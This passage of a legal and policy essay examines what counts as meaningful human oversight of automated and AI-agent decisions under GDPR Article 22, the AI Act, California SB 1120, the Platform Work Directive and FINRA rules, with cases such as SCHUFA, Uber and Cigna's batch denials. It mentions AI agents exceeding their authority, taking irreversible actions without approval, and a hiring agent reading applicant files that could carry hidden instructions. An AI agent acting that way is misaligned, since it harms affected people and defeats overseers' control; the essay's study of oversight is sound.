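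This limit gives companies a second reason to claim human involvement. If the claim succeeds, the company avoids the prohibition and also owes less explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

### When the score is already the decision

In the Uber case, the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers. Two companies were involved in case C-634/21, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her loan application. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

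The Court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the bank would usually be unable to explain how the agency had arrived at the score.

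A similar problem could arise when a software company runs a recruitment agent and sends its ranking of candidates to an employer. If the employer's recruiter follows the ranking almost every time, the software company may be taking solely automated decisions, even though the recruiter signs every rejection. It is less clear how the judgment applies when the employer runs the agent itself. A court could then go directly to the question from the Uber case and ask what the recruiter contributed.

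The Court set no percentage at which someone draws "strongly" on a score, and choosing one would be hard. A recruiter who confirms 196 of 200 proposed rejections may have read every application or none, so evidence of how the recruiter worked matters more than the confirmation rate.

Dutch authorities have considered a related practice, in which software selects people for closer examination. According to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, the data protection authority had concluded that such automated risk selection needs no specific legislation if any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human intervention. Under the same condition, the recruitment agent would not send the rejection email or change the candidate's status until the recruiter had decided.

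### The Uber fine and other recent rulings

Timing was central to a much larger case against Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the company €824.99 million for making automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that the software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily if it suspected fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low.

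CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute its decisions, according to Reuters' *Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* (2026).

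In the 2023 case, people had taken part in the decisions, but Uber could not show that they had influenced them. In the 2026 decision, the regulator found that nobody had taken part. The fine therefore gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be, but it shows that even a temporary measure can be a significant decision, since drivers lost their income through Uber as soon as the software blocked them. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026)). An agent that suspends an account and then asks a person to confirm the suspension would have the same problem.

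Other recent cases mostly concern credit scores. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. PPC Land also mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit indicators, a German order of November 2025 requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling of August 2026 against a solar company's automated credit checks. None of these outcomes appears to have depended on how carefully a human had reviewed the result, so the Amsterdam judgment is still the better guide to that question.

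### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus on AI that postponed the high-risk rules. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, the new article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of prohibiting them with limited exceptions. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

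The member states seem to have moved away from this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft dated 20 February, appears to drop the changes to Article 22. In August, PPC Land still described the law as in flux, and the existing article continues to apply until the EU adopts a new one.

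The Commission's proposal kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so companies and courts would still have to decide whether a person was meaningfully involved. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposal, though, and this may be true of the contract exception.

### The British and Californian definitions

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article the country inherited from the EU and put the words "meaningful human involvement" into law. California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement using three conditions.

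| Law | What counts as human involvement | What follows if it is missing | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | More than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (regulators' guidelines) | Prohibition, unless the contract, legal authorisation or consent exception applies | 25 May 2018 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision, with regard to the extent of profiling | Permission for most decisions, subject to safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
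| California: regulations on automated decision-making technology | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision | Duties to give notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out | In force 1 January 2026; compliance for existing uses by 1 January 2027 |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* reproduces the British requirement to consider, among other things, how far a decision is reached through profiling when judging whether human involvement is meaningful. The provision doesn't specify how much weight profiling should have. Presumably, the more a decision depends on an automated profile, the more a company will have to show that its reviewer contributed. The government can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

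A failed review has milder consequences in Britain. An employer may generally let a machine make a significant decision alone if the employer informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Employers therefore have less reason to claim falsely that a busy recruiter made the decision.

California's regulations apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Their definition of human involvement is the most concrete of the three. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have authority to make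 or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition requires the reviewer to act, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires that overseers be able to act. A recruiter who reads only the agent's ranking and clicks "approve" would probably not meet this condition, since the applications are also relevant to the decision. But the definition does not expressly address workload, and a business could argue that a very quick look at each application still counted as analysis.

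### What a recruiter would have to do before signing

Suppose the recruitment agent proposes 200 rejections and shows the recruiter a table with a score and a one-line reason for each. One click would approve them all. Article 22 protects each applicant individually, so that click counts as 200 decisions. If the recruiter spends an hour on the table, each applicant gets 18 seconds. No regulator has set a minimum review time, but it would be hard to argue that 18 seconds is enough to read and consider a CV.

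To satisfy the EU test, the recruiter would need to see the applications as well as the agent's account of them, know the agent's main weaknesses, and be able to take a person off the list without a manager's permission. The emails could not be sent until this review was done. The recruiter would also need to know about earlier steps that narrowed the choice. If the agent had discarded thirty applications because it could not read the files, those applicants would not appear in the table, and no human would have made a decision about them.

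Some of this work can happen earlier. The Dutch draft suggests having reviewers sometimes decide before they see the algorithm's result, so that the organisation can compare the two. It also suggests mixing cases that the algorithm did not select into those that it did. A recruiter who assessed twenty applications without the ranking, for example, would find it harder to accept the agent's ranking of the other 180 out of habit. The employer would also learn whether the recruiter's judgement differs from the agent's.

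### Records that could prove a real review

A log with the recruiter's name and the time of approval would prove little, since Uber's two-person procedure did not convince the appeal court. For each applicant, the employer would need a record of what the recruiter saw and opened, any information they added or corrected, any contact with the applicant, and a short reason for the decision. The reason should come from the recruiter, because if the agent drafts it, the record shows only that the recruiter accepted more of the agent's output.

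The employer would also need evidence about the review process as a whole. Under the 2017 guidelines, organisations should record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of using personal data. Training records and caseloads would help show whether the recruiter was competent and had enough time. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final Dutch guidance, published that July, calls for monitoring that includes measuring how often reviewers override the algorithm.

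Override rates are useful but easy to misread. A recruiter who has never changed any of 5,000 recommendations will have trouble proving any influence on the outcome. There is no correct rate, however. A rate of 5% looks better than zero, but an employer could reach that or any other target by telling recruiters to change a few results. Examples of changed decisions, with the reasons for each change, would be more persuasive.

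PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) mentions tests with planted errors as another form of evidence. These tests avoid part of this problem because the employer knows the right answer. The employer could insert twenty plainly wrong recommendations, stop them from reaching real applicants, and count how many the recruiter catches. A good result would show that the recruiter can find errors under normal working conditions. If an applicant later goes to court, the employer would still need the record of that person's case to show that the recruiter looked at the application properly.

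## Sector rules that require a human to decide or supervise

The GDPR applies the same test to automated decisions about people, whether they concern a loan or a job. Sector rules can be more exact about who must act, when, and what that person must look at. In US health insurance, a clinician must make the decision before an insurer refuses care or payment as medically unnecessary. In EU platform work, such as food delivery and ride-hailing through an app, a human must make any decision to suspend a worker, but software may make many other decisions, which the worker can then ask the platform to review. US securities firms must have a reasonable system of supervision, but they mostly choose where in it a person checks an agent's work.

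| Rule | Who must act | When | What they must examine | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance: California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Before a denial, delay or change on grounds of medical necessity | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Written policies; software open to inspection |
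| Platform work: Article 10(5) | A human being | Before a suspension, termination or similar decision | Not specified | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect |
| Platform work: Article 11 | The platform | After the worker asks; reply within two weeks | The decision the worker disputes | A substantiated written reply |
| Securities: FINRA Rule 3110 | The firm and its supervisors | At points set by the firm's procedures | Whatever those procedures reasonably require | Written procedures, records of reviews, tests of the system |
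| Securities: FINRA Rule 2210, as it stands | A qualified principal (a registered supervisor) | Before the firm uses most retail communications | The communication | A record of the approval |

### Health insurance: a clinician must make the denial

When a doctor requests or bills for a treatment, the insurer may check whether the patient needs it, a process called utilisation review. *California SB 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, regulates the use of AI and other software in this process. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), only a licensed physician or health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The statute requires that person to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical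 history and the individual circumstances.

A California Assembly committee analysis shows that the state had long reserved such denials for clinicians. The new law added limits on the software and specified what the clinician must consider. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* (2024), would have required a licensed physician to supervise the use of AI tools that inform these decisions. A doctor could perhaps have met that duty by monitoring a tool's overall performance without reviewing any individual patient's case. The enacted version applies the duty to each decision.

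California's SB 1120 covers reviews before, during and after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*. Insurers call the last kind "retrospective" because it follows the treatment, but a clinician must still decide before the insurer refuses to pay for, say, a blood test the patient has already had.

Suppose an insurer's agent collects a patient's records, compares them with the coverage criteria and drafts a refusal. A physician's final sign-off fits the wording of SB 1120 if the letter is still unsent and the physician has considered the patient's history, not just approved the draft because it reads well. The requirement is harder to apply when the physician carefully reads the agent's two-page summary of a 200-page record. The statute doesn't say that the physician must open the original, but a summary can leave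 out a note that would have changed the decision, and the physician would have no way of knowing.

To show compliance, insurers must describe the software's use and oversight in their written policies, review its performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. These documents don't show whether a physician read a particular patient's file.

### Medicare Advantage and newer state laws

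Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Federal regulations require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary. The reviewer needs expertise appropriate to the requested service, so a plan would have difficulty defending the use of a general pool of doctors to sign off on all denials. The plan must base its decision on the patient's history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which oversees the plans, told them that an algorithm may assist with these decisions. But an algorithm that decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own record does not comply.

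Other states have since passed their own laws. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This comes close to a legal ban on automation bias, though a breach would be hard to prove. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part, but it still allows automated administrative support.

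The Texas wording creates the most legal risk for the use of agents. If an agent proposes a refusal and a doctor agrees after reading the file, the agent arguably made part of the determination. It would be safer for the agent to collect the records without recommending an outcome. In Arizona, an agent could recommend a refusal as long as the medical director reached an independent view.

### Cigna's batch denials

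Requiring a doctor's signature does little if nobody specifies what has to happen before the doctor signs. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the PxDx system at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it accepts each one. Software compares claims with the list and flags mismatches, and company doctors then sign the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said submitting fifty denials took about ten seconds.

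According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In a statement to PBS, Cigna said automation gave medical directors more time for complex reviews.

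The evidence against Cigna's account is fairly strong. The numbers come from Cigna's own documents, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers represent denials. Much of the description of the doctors' work comes from anonymous former employees, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to deny claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list is medically sound, reading the file may rarely change the result.

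At least one denial based on Cigna's PxDx list was later reversed. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and on appeal a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test itself had found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often the list was wrong, and neither would appeals, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would challenge a PxDx denial.

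A rule that only reserved the decision for a doctor might not have stopped PxDx, because a doctor signed every denial. One former Cigna executive recalled worrying about a "legal gray zone" before the company's lawyers approved the idea. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement of objective and flexible review. SB 1120 is clearer still because it requires a reviewer to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

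PxDx matched codes against a list. An agent that reads the whole file and writes a reasoned refusal would probably make fewer crude mistakes, but its letter could be more persuasive to the doctor who signs than a mismatched code, and could take longer to check.

### The lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they allege that PxDx deprived them of the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

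UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a similar dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool's estimates to end coverage against the advice of treating doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

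In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court could examine whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise. If this argument succeeds, patients could hold an insurer to its own description of human review, even where no statute sets out what the reviewer must do. Both 2025 rulings concerned only whether the complaints could proceed, so they did not establish how the reviewers had worked.

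### Platform work: human decisions and later reviews

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally detrimental decision (Article 10(5)). Under the directive's preamble, restrictions include any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, such as reduced access to assignments.

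Software may make other decisions, such as which courier gets an order and how much the courier earns for it. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform refuses to pay for completed work or changes an essential part of the contract, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

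If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must make the correction within two weeks of making the decision, but it has two weeks from the worker's request for a review to reply. A courier who asks for a review ten days after the decision could receive the answer on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

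Final sign-off can satisfy Article 10(5) only if the account stays open until a person has decided. An agent could collect evidence of suspected fraud and propose a suspension, which an employee would then accept or reject. Blocking the driver first and asking for confirmation afterwards would not be enough, and it also causes trouble under data protection law. Article 10(5) makes no exception for urgent cases, so a platform that wants to suspend drivers at night needs someone on duty to decide.

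The paragraph doesn't say what this person must examine. Read literally, the paragraph would allow an employee to simply click through a list of suspensions. A court would probably reject that reading, because the directive adds to the GDPR, whose test of meaningful human involvement still applies. But a driver in the EU would have to argue from that general test, while SB 1120 gives a regulator a list of what the clinician should have considered.

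The directive goes further than the AI Act on the workload of overseers, which the Act does not mention. Article 10(2) requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The paragraph covers staff assigned to oversight and evaluation, but does not expressly extend to the employee who decides on a suspension.

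At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, and involve their representatives in the evaluation. The evaluation might show that the software gives fewer orders to couriers who have been ill. If it shows that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform has to take steps to prevent such decisions in the future, and may have to stop using the system.

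Requiring a human decision before a suspension makes sense if software often suspends the wrong people. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so they give only a rough idea of the error rate. A later review also doesn't prevent the loss of income while a driver waits, which could be two weeks.

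### Only four states met the deadline

EU member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that about ten more had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight states that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

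On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Court of Justice can fine states that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

A directive generally does not bind a private company until a state has turned it into national law. A driver in Berlin therefore can't yet rely on Article 10(5) against a platform and has to use Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions for contracts and consent. Once the national laws are in place, data protection authorities will enforce the rules on automated systems, with fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose evidence, which could help a driver find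 out whether anyone looked at the case.

### Securities: a duty to supervise

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokerage firms in the United States under government supervision. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, states that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. A firm that relies on AI in its supervisory system may need to consider how reliable and accurate the model is.

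FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025 and discussed the risks of AI agents in it for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks it lists include agents acting without human validation and approval, agents exceeding their authority, and chains of steps that are difficult to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to have a "human in the loop", but does not specify where. It also suggests that they consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, and how to track and restrict its actions.

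*Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert, January 2026), a post by a senior FINRA executive, describes the agents that firms were starting to explore. Some write software or investigate possible fraud. Others analyse the market, generate trading strategies and carry out the trades, with varying levels of human oversight. The post says it creates no new requirements or interpretations. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's supervisory and record-keeping obligations change materially once a system can act as well as generate content. That seems right in practice, even though the text of the rules is the same, because a supervisory system that was reasonable for a chatbot may not be reasonable for an agent that trades.

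Rule 3110 permits final sign-off but does not generally require it. A firm's procedures must include a registered principal's written review of its transactions, but this can happen after the event, and the firm may choose which transactions to review according to risk. Approving the finished text could be a reasonable control for an agent that drafts a research summary. But if an agent makes two thousand trades in a morning, a supervisor who signs the report at noon can't undo them all, so the firm would probably also need to limit what the agent may buy and how much it may spend.

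Firms show compliance by producing their written procedures and records that they followed them. A related rule requires them to test those procedures and report to senior management each year. Unlike in the other two sectors, an examiner can criticise a badly designed system before it has harmed a customer. One missed error also doesn't prove that the system was unreasonable.

A system has to be written down, but few US advisory firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw (2026) in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*. In Britain, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the financial regulator leaves responsibility with the firm and its senior managers when they use AI agents, much as a lawyer remains responsible for a court filing drafted by software.

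### FINRA's proposal to require fewer approvals

One securities rule, Rule 2210, does require final sign-off. A qualified principal must review and approve most communications to retail customers before the firm uses them. If an agent writes an advertisement for a fund, the principal satisfies the rule by reviewing and approving the finished text before it is published.

On 9 July 2026, FINRA published a proposal to relax this requirement. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) cites changes in social media and advances in generative AI as reasons to replace approval before use with risk-based supervision. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* says the volume of AI-generated content makes it hard to approve everything in advance. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) ranks the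 proposal among the most significant changes to the supervision of brokers' communications in over a decade.

Under the proposed change to FINRA's Rule 2210, each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which communications still need a principal's approval (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026, *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*). A firm might still require approval for advertisements for complex products but let an agent publish routine posts that nobody has read. The comment period ended on 11 September 2026, and the present rule remains in force until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that oversees FINRA, approves a change.

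Cigna faced the same problem of volume. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. California's law imposes that cost for medical denials, whereas FINRA would let firms avoid it for communications they consider low-risk. The difference is arguably justified because a firm can withdraw or correct a misleading post, though some customers may have acted on it by then. A firm that reads fewer posts in advance would need to check enough afterwards to find out whether it had judged the risk correctly.

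## Legal arguments over whether final sign-off is enough

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Unlike California's health insurance law, it does not specify when a reviewer must act or what the reviewer must consider. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who looks at an agent's work only once, at the end, can effectively oversee the agent. No court has had to decide, because the article will not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027.

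In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 400 applications for a job. Its AI hiring agent reads and scores them, emails 360 rejections and puts the other 40 applicants on a shortlist. A recruiter then spends 20 minutes on the shortlist, an average of 30 seconds per applicant, and signs it without looking at any of the rejected applications.

### The case for a final review

The argument that a final review is enough starts with the wording of Article 14, which requires that overseers have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also has a special rule that people must confirm biometric matches before anyone acts on them, which would be largely unnecessary if the rest of the article already required prior approval.

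Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, builds on this argument in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. He distinguishes when a person reviews results from how many they review. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene in a system or stop it, which could mean catching every faulty result or correcting a faulty system for the future. On the second reading, reviewing results after they take effect, or reviewing only some of them, may be enough to comply. If people can still disregard or reverse the results, Wojdyło would allow an employer to review only those that affected people challenge, though it would be good practice to test others periodically.

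Nannini, Smith and colleagues, who criticize final review, agree in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act does not generally require human approval before each decision. They argue that the right kind of oversight depends on how much risk remains after the provider's other precautions, and that an action needs no prior approval if the remaining risk is acceptable without it.

A further, practical argument for final sign-off is that a recruiter will probably give more attention to a single review of the finished work than to each of 400 permission prompts, and only the finished work shows how the candidates compare.

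Final sign-off can also count as advance review. For Wojdyło, review is in advance if it happens before the output has an effect in the world, even if the system has already produced the output. By this definition, a developer who reads a pull request before accepting it is reviewing in advance, as would be a recruiter who signed before any email went out.

An obvious objection to the "proportionate" standard is that an employer who finds careful review expensive will call it disproportionate, and an authority may struggle to prove otherwise. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI oversight, Bauer (2026) points out that Article 14 requires people to be capable of oversight, but regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone. Bauer adds that people lose this capability when the system works well, because they get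 little practice at correcting it.

Wojdyło replies to the first part of this that proportionality can change how intensive oversight is, but people must still be able to stop the system and to prevent or reverse its undesirable effects. If this makes some systems slower, Wojdyło accepts that as necessary for real oversight. The reply doesn't solve the problem of proof, but it limits what the employer in the example can claim. Even if the employer may review a selection of results, the shortlist is a poor selection because it leaves out every application that the agent rejected.

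### When the emails have already gone

Final sign-off can't prevent an action the agent has already taken. Nannini and colleagues count emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases to live systems as irreversible. They argue that retrospective review alone is not enough if that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system would then need confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where technically possible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

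Their paper dates from April 2026, before the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, so they expected enforcement to begin that August. Their argument about irreversible actions does not depend on when enforcement begins.

Wojdyło defends final review but reaches nearly the same conclusion about irreversible results. Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. If the Act required both, every high-risk system would need reversible outputs, which would in effect ban many systems in critical infrastructure and medicine. Wojdyło therefore reads them as alternatives. If nobody can undo a result, the overseer must be able to decide beforehand not to use the system, which requires seeing each case before the result takes effect.

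Wojdyło's example is software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it classifies as cheating. A student wrongly removed loses the chance to sit the exam, so a person needs to examine each proposed removal before it happens, with enough time to do so.

The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, because both make the answer depend on whether someone can still undo the agent's action. The harder question is what counts as undoing it. The employer can email a rejected applicant the next day to apologise, and this arguably reverses the "output", which is the word Article 14 uses. But the applicant may already have accepted another job, and once the employer has filled the position, the applicant has lost the chance just as the student has. A rejection can be reversed only if someone discovers the mistake within a few days or weeks, and in the example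 nobody is looking for mistakes among the 360.

According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. The hiring agent arguably combines all three, because it reads documents from strangers that could contain hidden instructions to it, handles personal histories, and rejects applicants.

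Critics of prior approval will object that it brings back the problem final review was meant to solve. Nobody can unsend an email, so a strict rule could require the recruiter to approve 360 rejections and another 400 messages that only acknowledge an application. Nannini and colleagues partly avoid this by treating irreversibility as a reason for prior approval only when the risk is unacceptable, so acknowledgements, which harm nobody, would not need it. They also suggest that software hold back only the steps that depend on a pending decision. The hiring agent could then arrange interviews with the strongest candidates while the rejections wait for the recruiter.

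Their own standard goes further than a list of actions that need approval. It would match the level of oversight to the risk of each action, so a credit score close to the lender's threshold would get more attention than a clear case. They concede that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents does this. Simply holding outgoing rejections would not fully meet that standard, but it would solve most of the timing problem in the example.

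### Setting the limits before the agent starts

Some harm is hard to find in any single action. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum and three co-authors describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern but would have found nothing wrong with any one refusal.

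Approving each refusal wouldn't reveal the pattern, and would defeat the purpose of having the agent. A review at the end of the week could reveal it, but only after students had gone without supervision, and only if the reviewer knew what to look for. Baum and colleagues conclude that the main standard for judging an agent's work must exist before the agent starts. In their proposal, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purpose of the task, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules give no clear answer, and when it must hand over to a person. After each run, that person examines the records and revises the agenda.

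The agenda might allow the hiring agent to draft rejections but not send them, forbid it from giving a low score because of a career break, and require it to hand over any file it cannot read. The recruiter who later reviews the work could then check it against these rules rather than rely only on a general impression that the shortlist looks sensible.

Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. In their view, people can understand and monitor the agent if they can inspect its whole course of action, and an agenda that states reasons helps them interpret its output. They can override or stop the agent if they can change the agenda and if automatic alarms bring a person in when necessary. The comparison omits awareness of automation bias, which is also on the Act's list of abilities. This omission matters because someone who has written careful instructions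 may be more inclined to trust the result.

On their reading, Article 26 could require the deployer to write the agenda, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it. They leave open whether writing an agenda might be a substantial modification of the system that makes the deployer a provider. A recruitment department would want to know this before writing its agenda.

The main objection is that an agenda can become another document that nobody uses. Baum and colleagues raise this themselves and call the danger "oversight theatre". They reply that an agenda that includes reasons can be distinguished from a compliance form, that examining the agent's whole course of action is different from filing its logs, and that the person in charge still has to answer for harm even when all the paperwork is in order. They accept that this makes an illusion of control easier to recognise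 but does not prevent it.

Their account also covers a single person who supervises one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can extend to institutions. An employer is an institution, and it is less clear who should have noticed the pattern when a personnel manager may write the agenda, a recruiter may sign the shortlist, and a software company may control what the agent can be told.

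Baum and colleagues want limits set in advance to complement intervention during and after the work, so final sign-off still has a role. They think the evidence on agents in use suggests that current systems do not meet their conditions. They therefore conclude, more strictly than the lawyers, that if effective oversight of high-risk agents requires meeting these conditions, companies should wait to deploy the agents until they do.

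### Doubts about oversight mandates

Other scholars doubt that a legal duty of human oversight offers much protection at any stage. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can correct an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, although the vast majority of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably. It argues that the policies then create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and harder to hold its vendor or the policymakers accountable.

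Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public body would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review both. Applied to the hiring agent, this would require the employer to test whether recruiters can find wrongly rejected applicants before relying on them to do so.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to compensate for a machine's weaknesses, but that the combination has weaknesses of its own. They recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system and being clear about what the person is there to do. That may be to correct errors, give reasons, treat those affected with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down.

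Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, also wants lawmakers to define the overseer's role in advance. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink thinks people are not very good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but can give affected people the hearing they are entitled to. The recruiter in the example has been given the job that people are less suited to, checking the agent's selection at high speed, and no rejected applicant gets to speak to anyone.

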